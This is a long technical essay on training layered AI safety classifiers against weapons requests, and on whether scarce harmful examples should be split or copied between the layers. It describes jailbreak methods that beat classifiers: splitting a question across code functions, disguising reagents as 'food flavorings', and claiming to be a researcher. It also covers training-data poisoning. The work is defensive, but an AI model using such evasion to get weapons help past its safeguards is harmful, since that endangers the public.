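# Splitting scarce examples of catastrophic requests between AI safety classifiers

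## Layered safeguards, rare harms and the idea of dividing the training data

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models run such classifiers mainly to keep people from getting serious help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. They usually run more than one, because one classifier may stop an attacker who gets past another. This protection is weaker if all the classifiers learned from the same examples, because they may then miss the same requests. One remedy is to train each classifier on its own share of the data, but real examples of serious weapons requests are so few that each share may be too small to learn from.

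No published study appears to have measured this trade-off in deployed safeguards. The closest evidence, which only partly applies, comes from fraud detection, privacy research, statistical theory and machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model).

### From labelled examples to a threshold

The classifier, often a small language model, learns from texts that a person or another model has labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters so that harmful texts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Training usually does this by reducing a total called binary cross-entropy, to which a harmful example with score *p* adds −log *p* and a harmless one adds −log(1 − *p*). A badly misjudged example adds a large term, but each example adds only one, so a category that makes up one in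 250 examples has little influence on the total.

The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every request that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

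Developers can set a classifier's threshold by first fixing either its false-alarm rate or its recall, the share of target content it catches. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted how many attacks got through. OpenAI started with recall for a classifier that only had to tell biology from other topics. According to the July 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI chose a threshold with a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted the resulting false alarms.

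A slower monitor then had to pick out weapons help and risky "dual-use" help, which serves both legitimate research and weapons. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous items (its recall), and 64.7% of the items it flagged were dangerous (its precision). OpenAI had filled the test with hard cases, including successful jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so these figures don't estimate its performance on ordinary traffic.

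An average over all harmful requests can hide a failure on a small category. *Mining with Rarity*, Weiss's 2004 survey of how data-mining programs handle rare things, explains that when one class outnumbers another 90 to 10, performance on the common class counts nine times as much towards accuracy. Across 26 data sets, Weiss and a co-author found that the rules for the rarer class had two to three times the error rate of the rules for the common one. Weiss adds that with extreme imbalance, recall on the rare class is often zero. Those programs were not language models and the error rates may not transfer, but the point about averages holds for any classifier. Evaluators therefore need to measure tail recall, which is recall on the rare category alone.

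### The layers in use in 2026

A safeguard layer is one of several checks that a request or answer must pass, and a harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful requests that all layers miss. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, about 1% get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds no protection. Error correlation measures how much more often two layers miss the same request than they would if their misses were independent.

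The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the weapons safeguards around OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse, and its safety score on OpenAI's test of severe biology requests was 0.998, up from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast topical classifiers also scan every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. Some of them use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If any classifier raises a flag, a second model called a safety reasoner places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI also bans accounts and offers vetted life-science organisations a more permissive configuration. Its *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the company can make the model refuse more broadly for users flagged as potentially high risk.

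SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra on its own set of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the benign ones. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and answered 99%. Not all of Astra's answers to the remaining 17% or so were dangerous, since SecureBio had noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's non-refusals varied widely in risk.

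Anthropic's published design is leaner. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that requires almost no added computation. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from a small Claude model, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts, hired attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the target questions.

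Anthropic's newer models give such systems more to guard against. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic treats its model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as past the company's threshold for novel ones. It says the judgement about novel weapons is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

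When one classifier decides whether a request goes on to a second, a harmful request gets through the cascade if either classifier misses it, so the cascade counts as a single layer. Independence helps between the cascade and the model's own refusals, and among OpenAI's topical classifiers, any one of which can escalate a conversation. In Anthropic's system, it helps on escalated exchanges, where the probe's score can outweigh that of a classifier that has been fooled.

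### Where shared mistakes come from

A single attack could beat both classifiers in Anthropic's earlier system. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired an input classifier with an output classifier and trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues later reported that attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so that the input looked harmless, and then had the model disguise its answer, in some attacks by referring to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". These attacks probably succeeded mainly because each classifier checked only half of the exchange, rather than because the two shared training data. Replacing the input classifier with one that evaluates the question and answer together cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities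 by more than half.

In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues examined shared mistakes more directly. They compared the probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which attackers had tried to extract weapons information. The scores of the two fine-tuned classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the larger classifier. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two fine-tuned ones. All three had trained on the same kind of data, so classifiers can make less similar errors when one reads activations and the other reads text, even if the data isn't divided. The experiment didn't vary the data, so it doesn't show how much dividing it would add.

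OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but gives no measurements to show that this works. Layers trained separately can still share blind spots if they depend on the same examples, labellers, policy text or model for generating training data. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train the model, build the monitors and pick out accounts for review, so all of these safeguards could have missed a kind of request absent from that taxonomy. In Anthropic's system, the probe learned from labels produced by another classifier.

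That probe trained on only about a quarter of the available examples, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using more did not improve it. This is some evidence that data can be divided without weakening the classifiers, but it may not apply to real examples, which cannot be produced on demand. Anthropic's training pipeline generates synthetic examples about these weapons in bulk, so even a quarter of its output can include plenty of relevant ones.

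### Why real weapons examples are scarce

A rare positive is a real, correctly labelled example of the rare harmful category, here a request for serious help towards a mass-casualty weapon. Ordinary traffic contains very few. At a flag rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's system would refuse about 500 requests in a million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes that figure as refusals of harmless queries, which makes sense only if hardly any of the flagged requests were dangerous. The figure leaves out dangerous requests that the system missed, so it does not measure how common they are. OpenAI's work with Astra also suggests that real examples are scarce, because the company added synthetic cases to its monitor tests to cover behaviours it had not observed in production.

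Few people can label the candidates that do turn up. A question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory, and the harm can lie in one practical detail of the answer. OpenAI had biology experts label each test case for ChatGPT agent's monitor by hand and check their judgements against one another. It also recruited 16 attackers with biosafety-relevant doctorates, who sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and after manual review the company either fixed the gap or decided that the content was allowed. These 16 submissions got past working safeguards, so the campaign must have produced many more harmful requests, but experts would have to judge each one before it could be used as a training example.

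Labelling errors do the most harm to small categories. In Weiss's illustration, a program still learns a large region of the data despite four mislabelled points, but two are enough to make it miss a small region entirely.

Safety concerns also limit how widely developers can share such material. OpenAI treats the attack scenarios behind its biological safeguards as information hazards, meaning knowledge that could do harm merely by spreading, and shares them only with selected outside parties. Examples of weapons requests pose the same risk, particularly with the answers attached. A developer can hardly download a large public set of them or send them to an ordinary labelling firm, and it must secure every copy it stores.

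The 7,000 attack exchanges in the Anthropic study probably don't solve the scarcity of examples. They came from people paid to attack, and Anthropic's attack programmes set eight target questions for participants to answer. The exchanges are therefore likely to include many ways of disguising a request but a much narrower range of the questions a real weapon-builder might ask.

Weiss distinguishes relative rarity, a small share of a large data set, from absolute rarity, a small number of examples. A category that makes up 1% of ten million records has 100,000 examples, while 1% of a thousand records is only ten. Dividing a data set evenly keeps each category's share the same but leaves fewer examples of it in each part. Weiss describes a similar effect, called data fragmentation, in programs that learn by repeatedly splitting their data. The program can find only the patterns supported by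 the examples in each part, which is worst for categories that had few examples to begin with.

### A running example and four designs

To illustrate the choices with invented figures, suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled requests. Of these, 10,000 are harmful, and 400 of the harmful ones are rare positives related to weapons.

A classifier that missed all 400 weapons requests and got everything else right would have 99.6% accuracy and 96% recall on harmful requests overall, but its tail recall would be zero. Smaller failures are even harder to detect from these overall figures. If tail recall fell from 90% to 60%, the classifier would miss 120 more weapons requests, but overall recall would drop by only 1.2 percentage points and accuracy by 0.12.

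The developer can give these requests to its layers in four ways:

- In the undivided baseline, every layer trains on all 100,000 requests.
- In the full split, each request goes to one layer only, whether or not it concerns weapons.
- In the copy design, the layers divide the harmless requests between them and every layer receives all 400 weapons examples.
- In synthetic fill, each layer keeps its own share of the real weapons examples, and a language model writes enough new ones to make up the shortage.

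With four layers, the full split divides the real weapons examples evenly, leaving 100 for each layer. Synthetic fill adds 300 artificial examples per layer to bring each total to 400. Under the baseline and the copy design, every layer has the same 400 real examples, which makes them a shared source. Synthetic fill can also have a shared source if a single language model writes the missing examples for every layer.

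## The case for splitting everything, rare examples included

Splitting all the examples can make the system safer even if it makes every classifier worse. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of weapons requests, and always the same ones, so 10% get through. If dividing the 400 real examples between the layers raises each one's miss rate to 25% but makes the misses independent, only about 6% of weapons requests (0.25 × 0.25) get through. The split stops helping when each layer's miss rate reaches about 32%, because 0.32 squared is roughly 10%.

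*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) draws the same conclusion about AI safety techniques in general, that researchers should often choose a less reliable technique over a more reliable one that tends to fail when the others do. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) traces the idea of getting different mistakes from different data to Hansen and Salamon, who proposed in 1990 to train several neural networks, each on a different subset of the data.

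### A full split, step by step

The developer first groups the 100,000 requests by the user account, hired attacker or outside partner they came from, then assigns each whole group to one layer. Attackers tend to send many variants of a prompt that works, so dividing the requests one by one would put variants of the same trick into both layers' data. With two layers and an even division, each gets 50,000 requests, including 200 rare positives.

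Each share then goes to its own labelling team. The teams don't see each other's labels or discuss hard cases, and ideally they work from separately written guidelines. Each layer trains only on its own share, preferably from a different starting model. The developer stacks the layers so that a flag from either one blocks the request. Splitting the data also suits dangerous material, because neither team holds more than half of it.

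Builders of safety data sets often pool examples instead of splitting them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a corpus that merges nine existing data sets and relabels everything through one pipeline. Three models label each conversation, and human annotators settle only the cases where the models disagree. This makes the labels consistent, but if all three models mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, every classifier trained on the corpus gets the same wrong label.

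### Keeping a labelling mistake in one layer

Labels in this field are often wrong, or at least disputed. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public data set for safety classifiers. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

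Labelling mistakes can also follow a pattern. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging content against written policies, lists cases from the HarmBench test set in which human annotators had passed harmful material because the user claimed a professional role, such as journalist. The authors selected these cases, and their own system judged the annotators wrong, so we can't tell from the list how common the mistake is.

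Suppose a team makes this mistake with the 400 weapons examples and marks 40 of them as harmless because the writers claim to be vaccine researchers. If that team labels everything, dividing the examples afterwards doesn't help, because each layer gets about 20 of the wrong labels among its 200 examples and learns that the claim makes a weapons request harmless. If each layer has its own team, and only one team makes the mistake, the other layer still learns to flag such requests.

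As an invented example, a layer might normally miss 20% of weapons requests, but miss 80% of those that use the researcher story if it learned from the wrong labels. If the two layers' misses are otherwise independent, 64% of the requests that use the story get past both layers with one labelling team (0.8 × 0.8), and 16% do with two teams (0.8 × 0.2). If a tenth of weapons requests use the story, both layers miss 10% of all weapons requests with one team and about 5% with two. But an attacker who finds out that the story works will use it every time, so the gap between 64% and 16% matters more.

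Separate teams also make the mistake easier to find. In a full split, the examples that trained one layer are new to the other, so the developer can test each layer on 200 real weapons requests without holding any back from training. On the careful team's share, the faulty layer would miss 16 of the 20 researcher requests and 36 of the other 180, for a recall of 74%. If the careless team had labelled that share too, the 20 requests would count as harmless and the layer's recall would come out at 80%, with no sign of the mistake. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports the same effect in an experiment with artificial errors, where models seemed to perform well even with 25% of labels wrong when the same wrong labels were in both the training and the validation data. Testing across shares can't measure the joint miss rate, though, because every example has already trained one of the two layers.

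Both teams could label all 400 examples, with each layer training on its own team's labels, so that one team's labeling mistakes would affect only one layer. This doubles the expert hours, but it contains those mistakes as well as a full split does and gives each layer twice as many examples. Dividing the texts is therefore justified only if it also contains faults in the texts themselves, such as a planted example or a group of attackers who all asked the same sort of question.

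### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves that splitting the training data can limit the harm from planted examples. The method defends image classifiers against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the classifier later behaves. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of *k* parts based only on the example itself. One classifier trains on each part, and the most common answer among the *k* classifiers becomes the final answer.

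Adding or removing one example changes one part, so it can change at most one classifier's vote. Flipping a label also changes at most one vote if the formula ignores labels. Rewriting an example can change two votes, because it amounts to a removal plus an addition and the new version may land in a different part.

Suppose 51 classifiers vote 41 to 10 that a request is harmful, a lead of 31. Adding or removing one training example can switch at most one vote, which cuts the lead by two. Fifteen such changes, wherever the attacker makes them, leave the vote at 26 to 25 at worst. In general, the group can tolerate half as many changes as its lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. The guarantee also requires training to be exactly repeatable, so that an unchanged part of the data always produces the same classifier.

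Safeguard layers usually block a request if any one of them flags it, rather than taking a vote, but the number of flags still gives the minimum number of examples an attacker must change. If three layers flag a weapons request, an attacker has to spoil the data of all three to get it through, which takes at least three changed examples. If only one layer flags it, one change may be enough. Harmless requests are easier to disrupt under this rule than under a vote, because one spoiled layer can block them.

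But a hash function doesn't protect against the careless labelling team, because it would scatter that team's 40 wrong labels over all the parts, and every layer would learn from some of them. Assigning examples by source would keep those labels in one part. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed rule that depends only on the example, so their reasoning also covers this kind of assignment. If a whole source fails, only one layer trains on its examples, however bad they are.

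Splitting the data lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi divided the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes, into 50 parts, which gave each classifier about 100 images per class. Single classifiers averaged 56.4% accuracy and the vote reached 70.2%. With 250 parts, the figures fell to 35.2% and 55.7%. On handwritten digits, which are much easier, 1,200 classifiers with about 50 images each averaged 77.0% alone and reached 95.9% by vote. These were image classifiers, many of them trained from scratch, so the percentages probably don't transfer to fine-tuned language models. A stack of two or four layers also has far fewer classifiers than these groups to make up for weak ones.

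Older methods that train a group of classifiers on random samples are designed for accuracy, and their samples can overlap. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to draw a new random half of the data for each classifier. One bad example would then be in the training data of about half the classifiers.

They also tested a variant for cases where the examples are sound and only the labels may be wrong. Every classifier trains on all the images without labels, then on the labels from its own part alone. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, this raised the accuracy of single classifiers to 89.1% and of the vote to 90.9%, recovering most of the accuracy lost to splitting. A developer could similarly train every layer on the text of all the requests and divide only the labels, but would lose the protection against faults in the texts.

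According to *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the method works for classification but is poorly suited to models that generate text, and the paper proposes a different algorithm for those. The original guarantee can therefore cover safety classifiers but not the model's own refusals, which are generated text.

### Two banks exchange their fraud detectors

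Levine and Feizi proved a limit on damage, but their proof doesn't show that a classifier learns anything extra from separately gathered data. Research on credit-card fraud provides some evidence on that. In *Distributed Data Mining in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Chan, Fan and colleagues (1999) used 500,000 labelled transactions from each of two American banks, Chase and First Union. The law and competition restrict banks from sharing customer records, but a bank can share a trained fraud detector without the records.

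The researchers simulated such an exchange. They spread each bank's data over six sites and trained ten classifiers per site, using five algorithms on each of two months of data. At each site they also trained a metaclassifier to combine the outputs of classifiers from other sites, first from the same bank only and then from both banks. In some runs they pruned the group, dropping classifiers that added little. Chase's data had two fields that First Union's lacked, so they trained small "bridging" models to estimate First Union's missing values.

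| Savings in thousands of dollars | Chase | First Union |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 762 | 803 |
| Own bank's classifiers, all | 818 | 944 |
| Own bank's classifiers, pruned | 870 | 943 |
| Both banks' classifiers, all | 800 | 963 (942 without bridging) |
| Both banks' classifiers, pruned | 877 | 962 |

Chase gained $7,000, or 0.8%, from First Union's classifiers when the researchers pruned both groups. Without pruning, the imported classifiers cost Chase $18,000. First Union gained $19,000, or 2%, but only with bridging. The paper gives no error margins for these figures, and a difference of 0.8% could easily be noise.

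The figures also measure money saved, not recall. A missed fraud cost the full amount of the transaction and an alarm cost a fixed sum to investigate, so a bank could save more while catching fewer frauds if it caught the large ones. The researchers chose this measure deliberately. In *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, a later paper from the same project, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues call accuracy and similar statistics misleading for this purpose. A weapons classifier, though, should be judged by how many requests it misses, and the bank figures don't give that number.

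The banks also had plenty of examples. Fraud made up 20% of Chase's records (100,000 cases) and 15% of First Union's (75,000). The experiment compares each bank alone with the two together, so it shows a small benefit from adding a second source. It doesn't show that splitting 400 examples into two sets is better than keeping them in one. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers copied the fraud cases into every subset, which is the copy design.

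### Disjoint data and independent data

Chase and First Union had different customers and collected their records separately, whereas a developer that halves one pool of weapons requests draws both training sets from the same source. The two sets share no examples, but they aren't independent, because both lack whatever the pool lacks. If all 400 requests came from hired attackers working through the same eight target questions, as in Anthropic's attack programmes, neither layer has been trained on any other question. This is the main objection to the full split, and assigning requests by origin doesn't answer it if every origin belongs to the same programme.

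Random halving also tends to give both layers the same strengths. If the pool holds four examples of some trick, the chance that each half gets at least one is seven in eight.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how much disjoint data helps. They trained small models on credit and census records to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. Either all the models trained on the same *n* people, or each trained on a separate set of *n* people drawn at random from the same data. They then divided the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if the models' errors were independent, so independent errors give a ratio of 1. Two safeguard layers that miss the same 10% of requests would have a ratio of 10.

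Models trained on data from separate people usually, though not always, had the lower ratio, meaning they failed the same person less often. Error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The two conditions converged as the data sets grew, because large random samples from one population are much alike. Random halving should therefore make the classifiers differ most when the samples are small, which is also when losing examples harms a classifier most.

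The experiment doesn't measure that loss, because each model had *n* examples in both conditions and the separate condition therefore used two or three times as much data in total. A developer with 400 rare positives can't give two layers 400 different ones each. The near-identical error rates therefore don't mean that a fixed pool can be split without loss.

Collecting each classifier's data separately seems to make their errors differ more than randomly halving one data set does. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers and counted how often just one of a pair was right. Pairs that differed only in their random starting values disagreed least, and disagreement rose with differences in settings, then architecture, then training objective, then data set. Two classifiers trained very differently were right 76.5% and 75.5%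 of the time alone, and 83.4% together. Some models trained on other data were better at man-made objects, while the standard model was better at nature. The researchers suspect that this is because the other data set was collected independently.

The models that differed in data often differed in training objective too, and some had far more data, so the benefit can't all be credited to independent collection. The same paper cites earlier work in which neural networks trained on subsets of one data set were too inaccurate to make a good ensemble. Together, the two findings favour getting data from a second source over splitting one data set in half.

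### What separate sourcing demands

To get independent rare positives, a developer needs a second group of people who can think up serious weapons requests, working from their own list of target questions and without contact with the first group. It also needs a second set of experts to label the results. Anthropic's nuclear classifier gives an idea of the effort involved in creating one source. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed the company to see it.

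Even that didn't produce a stock of real examples. The agency had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked the classifier's verdicts. In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic also used synthetic prompts for training.

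A second source of comparable quality would probably have to be another government's weapons experts, and a company seems unlikely to be able to arrange that. Anthropic has instead offered its approach to other developers, who could build similar classifiers with the same agency. Each would gain a better classifier, but an indicator missing from the agency's list could then be missing from several companies' classifiers.

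Biology has more people to draw on. OpenAI found 16 people with relevant doctorates to attack ChatGPT agent, and a developer could split such a group into two teams of eight and give them different questions. The teams might still share blind spots from similar education, and a trick that only one team thinks of would train only one layer, whereas sharing the example would train both. Each layer would also learn from half as many real requests, and whether splitting improves the stack overall depends on how sharply detection of a rare class falls when its examples are split.

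## The case for giving every classifier all the rare examples

The copy design divides only the plentiful harmless requests among the classifiers. The argument for this design relies mostly on statistical results about logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. Training estimates the weights and the intercept from labelled examples. Anthropic's linear probe uses a similar weighted sum.

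### Precision depends on the number of rare examples

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, worked out how far the estimated weights typically fall from the true ones when positives are very rare. Textbook theory assumes that positives keep the same share of the data as it grows, and the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of examples. Wang lets that share fall towards zero while the number of positives, *N*₁, keeps growing. Under this assumption, a feature can raise the probability of a rare event while the event remains unlikely, as phoning while driving does with car accidents.

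Under these assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*₁ and does not depend on the total number of examples. Roughly speaking, once the classifier has seen a great many negatives, another one adds almost no information, and the remaining uncertainty is about what the positives look like.

The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having collected one sample rather than another. Cutting the number of positives, *N*₁, from 400 to 200 multiplies it by √2, or about a 41% increase. Splitting the 400 positives across four layers, with 100 each, doubles it.

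Wang tested the rule on simulated data sets of 1,000 to a million examples, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The average number of positives rose only from 20 to 160. As the data grew a thousandfold and the positives eightfold, the mean squared error of the slope (the weight on the single feature) fell about ninefold.

If the model is correct, the true weights give the highest possible recall at any given false-positive rate. Near that optimum, small errors in the weights reduce recall roughly in proportion to their square. Halving the number of positive examples makes the standard error 41% larger, so it about doubles the shortfall in recall. If a classifier trained on 400 examples were three percentage points below its best possible recall, training it on 200 would leave it about six points below. This approximation breaks down when the errors are large, as they may well be with a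 few dozen examples of a varied category.

Wang only conjectured that the rule holds beyond logistic regression. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proved it for a wider class of models, including neural networks whose output changes smoothly with their parameters. But the proof requires the data to determine every parameter uniquely, and large language models normally fail that condition because many different parameter settings give the same outputs. Both proofs also assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of positives grows, which poorly describes a probe with thousands of activations as inputs and 400 positives to train on. The 1/√*N*₁ rule is therefore a reasonable guess for real safeguards, not a proven result. Minimax theory, which studies the best worst-case guarantee any method can achieve,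 also suggests that the number of rare examples matters.

### Dividing the harmless examples costs little

Under the copy design, each layer has fewer negatives than in the undivided baseline. Wang also studied this setup, called "under-sampling", which keeps every positive and a random fraction of the negatives. If the remaining negatives still far outnumber the positives, the estimates are as precise as with all the data, at least in the limit of large samples. If the two numbers are similar, the estimates lose some precision, but the error still shrinks as 1/√*N*₁.

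One of his simulations had almost the same proportions as the running example, with 100,000 examples, about 0.4% of them positive. Keeping 0.5% of the negatives, about 500, lost significant information. Keeping more than 10% of them, about 10,000, was almost as good as keeping them all.

In the running example, suppose each layer's only job is to tell weapons requests from everything else. The 400 weapons requests are then its positives, and the other 99,600 requests, including harmful ones of other kinds, are its negatives. If four layers divide the negatives, each gets 24,900, and even ten layers would get almost 10,000 each. Dividing the negatives between any plausible number of layers should therefore reduce performance very little, whereas dividing the positives between ten layers would leave 40 for each.

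Wang also found that over-sampling, which repeats positives inside one training set, can make the estimates less precise. In the version he analysed, each positive gets a random number of extra copies, λ on average. With suitable weights, this multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². The worst case is one extra copy on average, which raises the variance by 25% and the standard error by about 12%. Precision falls because some positives, by chance, count more than others. The copy design avoids this loss because each layer's training set contains each positive once.

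### RANDOM and COPY

Li, Zhu and Wang (2023) directly compared the full split with the copy design in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. (This is Hansheng Wang, not the HaiYing Wang of the 2020 paper.) They studied data sets too large for one machine, which have to be spread across *K* machines. Their RANDOM strategy is a full split that assigns each example to a machine at random, and COPY is the copy design. Each machine fits its own logistic regression, and a central computer averages the *K* sets of weights into a single classifier.

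The paper's first theorem separates the error of the RANDOM average into noise and bias. Each machine's estimates are noisy because it has few positives, but the noise differs from machine to machine, so averaging reduces it to the level of a classifier trained on all the data. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because the machines have it in common. Logistic regression fitted to few positives tends to err in a particular direction, usually by exaggerating the weights. The bias is proportional to one over the number of positives per machine, or *K*/*N*₁, and the noise is proportional to 1/√*N*₁, so the ratio of bias to noise is of order *K*/√*N*₁. RANDOM therefore matches training on all the data only when *K* is small compared with √*N*₁.

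With 400 positives, √*N*₁ is 20. For two parts the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, so the bias is small compared with the noise. For 20 parts the ratio is 1, so the bias is about as large as the noise. These ratios are only rough, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified. The theorem also requires the number of positives on each machine to grow at least as fast as the square of the logarithm of *N*. For 100,000 examples that square is about 133, so the 20 positives per machine in the 20-part split may be too few for the theorem to apply.

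COPY avoids this bias because every machine has all the positives. But each machine has only one in *K* negatives, so positives are *K* times as common relative to negatives as they are in the full data, and the estimated intercept is too high by log *K*. Li and colleagues show that subtracting log *K* corrects this. Averaging the machines' estimates is still less precise than training on all the data, unless the negatives on each machine far outnumber the positives.

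The paper's preferred remedy is to count every negative *K* times in training. Each negative is on only one machine, so it counts once after averaging over *K* machines. Every positive is on all *K* machines, so it also counts once on average. The examples then have the same combined effect on the weights as if one machine had held all the data. The paper's third theorem shows that, for large samples, this reweighted COPY average has the same error distribution as the estimator trained on all the data, whatever the ratio of positives to negatives on each machine, as long as the positives don't vastly outnumber the negatives.

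Simulations with 500 repetitions measured the root mean square error of the averaged weights, where lower is better. They used enough machines that positives outnumbered negatives by about 1.5 to 1 on each COPY machine, which makes the test hard for COPY.

| Examples | Machines | RANDOM | COPY, intercept corrected | COPY, negatives reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
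| 100,000 | 36 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 500,000 | 63 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

With 10,000 examples, reweighted COPY nearly matched the estimator trained on all the data, which had an error of 0.061. RANDOM did much worse because its bias was 0.055, against 0.018 for reweighted COPY. Their noise was similar, at 0.067 and 0.063. The ratio of positives to negatives implies about 800 positives in that run, so RANDOM gave each of the 17 machines fewer than 50. COPY without reweighting was slightly worse than RANDOM at the three larger sizes. So copying the positives doesn't help if each part has too few negatives and nothing corrects for the shortage. When Li and colleagues used only two to five machines, the differences between the averaged estimators disappeared.

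They then tested the methods on finding traffic signs in photographs of Swedish roads. A pretrained image network turned each of 1,970 photographs into a grid of 1,200 cells with 512 features per cell, and a logistic regression predicted whether each cell contained a sign. Only 0.225% of the 2.4 million cells contained one. With 50 machines, RANDOM gave each machine about a hundred positives, and *K*/√*N*₁ was around 0.7.

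For each test image, they set the threshold as high as they could while still catching every cell with a sign, then counted the false alarms. The typical image had 1.88 false alarms with reweighted COPY, the same as with training on all the data. COPY without reweighting had 2.20, and RANDOM had 2.52, about a third more than reweighted COPY. This is the closest of their tests to a safeguard, because a simple classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network works much like a linear probe. But a developer couldn't set the threshold this way on live traffic, because it requires the test labels.

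### Safeguard layers act singly

Li and colleagues score one averaged classifier, but a safeguard stack doesn't average its layers' weights. Each layer makes its own decision, so averaging can't cancel its noise. In a full split, each layer trains on 1/*K* of the positives, which makes its standard error √*K* times that of a layer trained on all of them.

| Layers (*K*) | Positives per layer in a full split | Bias of the average relative to its noise (*K*/√400) | Noise in a single layer, as a multiple of the noise with all 400 |
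|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

With two or four layers, the bias in the theorem matters little, and the main problem is the noise in each layer. The paper's headline comparison therefore understates how much a full split would weaken layers that act alone.

Li and colleagues also report errors for single machines before averaging. RANDOM was always the worst, as its smaller number of positives would suggest. Of the two COPY versions, the one with reweighted negatives is best after averaging, but the one with the intercept correction is better for a layer that acts alone. With 10,000 examples, a single machine had an error of 0.094 with the intercept correction and 0.121 with reweighted negatives.

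The plain version also suits safeguards because an intercept that is too high doesn't change how requests are ranked. It adds the same amount to every example's score before the score is converted to a probability. A developer who sets the threshold to reach a chosen false-positive rate therefore corrects for the high intercept automatically.

Li and colleagues report that with only two to five machines, the differences between single machines were also much smaller. A typical safeguard stack has that many classifiers, so this result counts somewhat against the copy design. But by Wang's rule, a RANDOM machine should still have √2 to √5 times the error of a machine with all the positives. Their simulations also used more than 400 positives, from roughly 800 in the smallest to 18,000 in the largest, and with that many, even a much larger relative error can be small in absolute terms.

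### Fraud cases copied into four subsets

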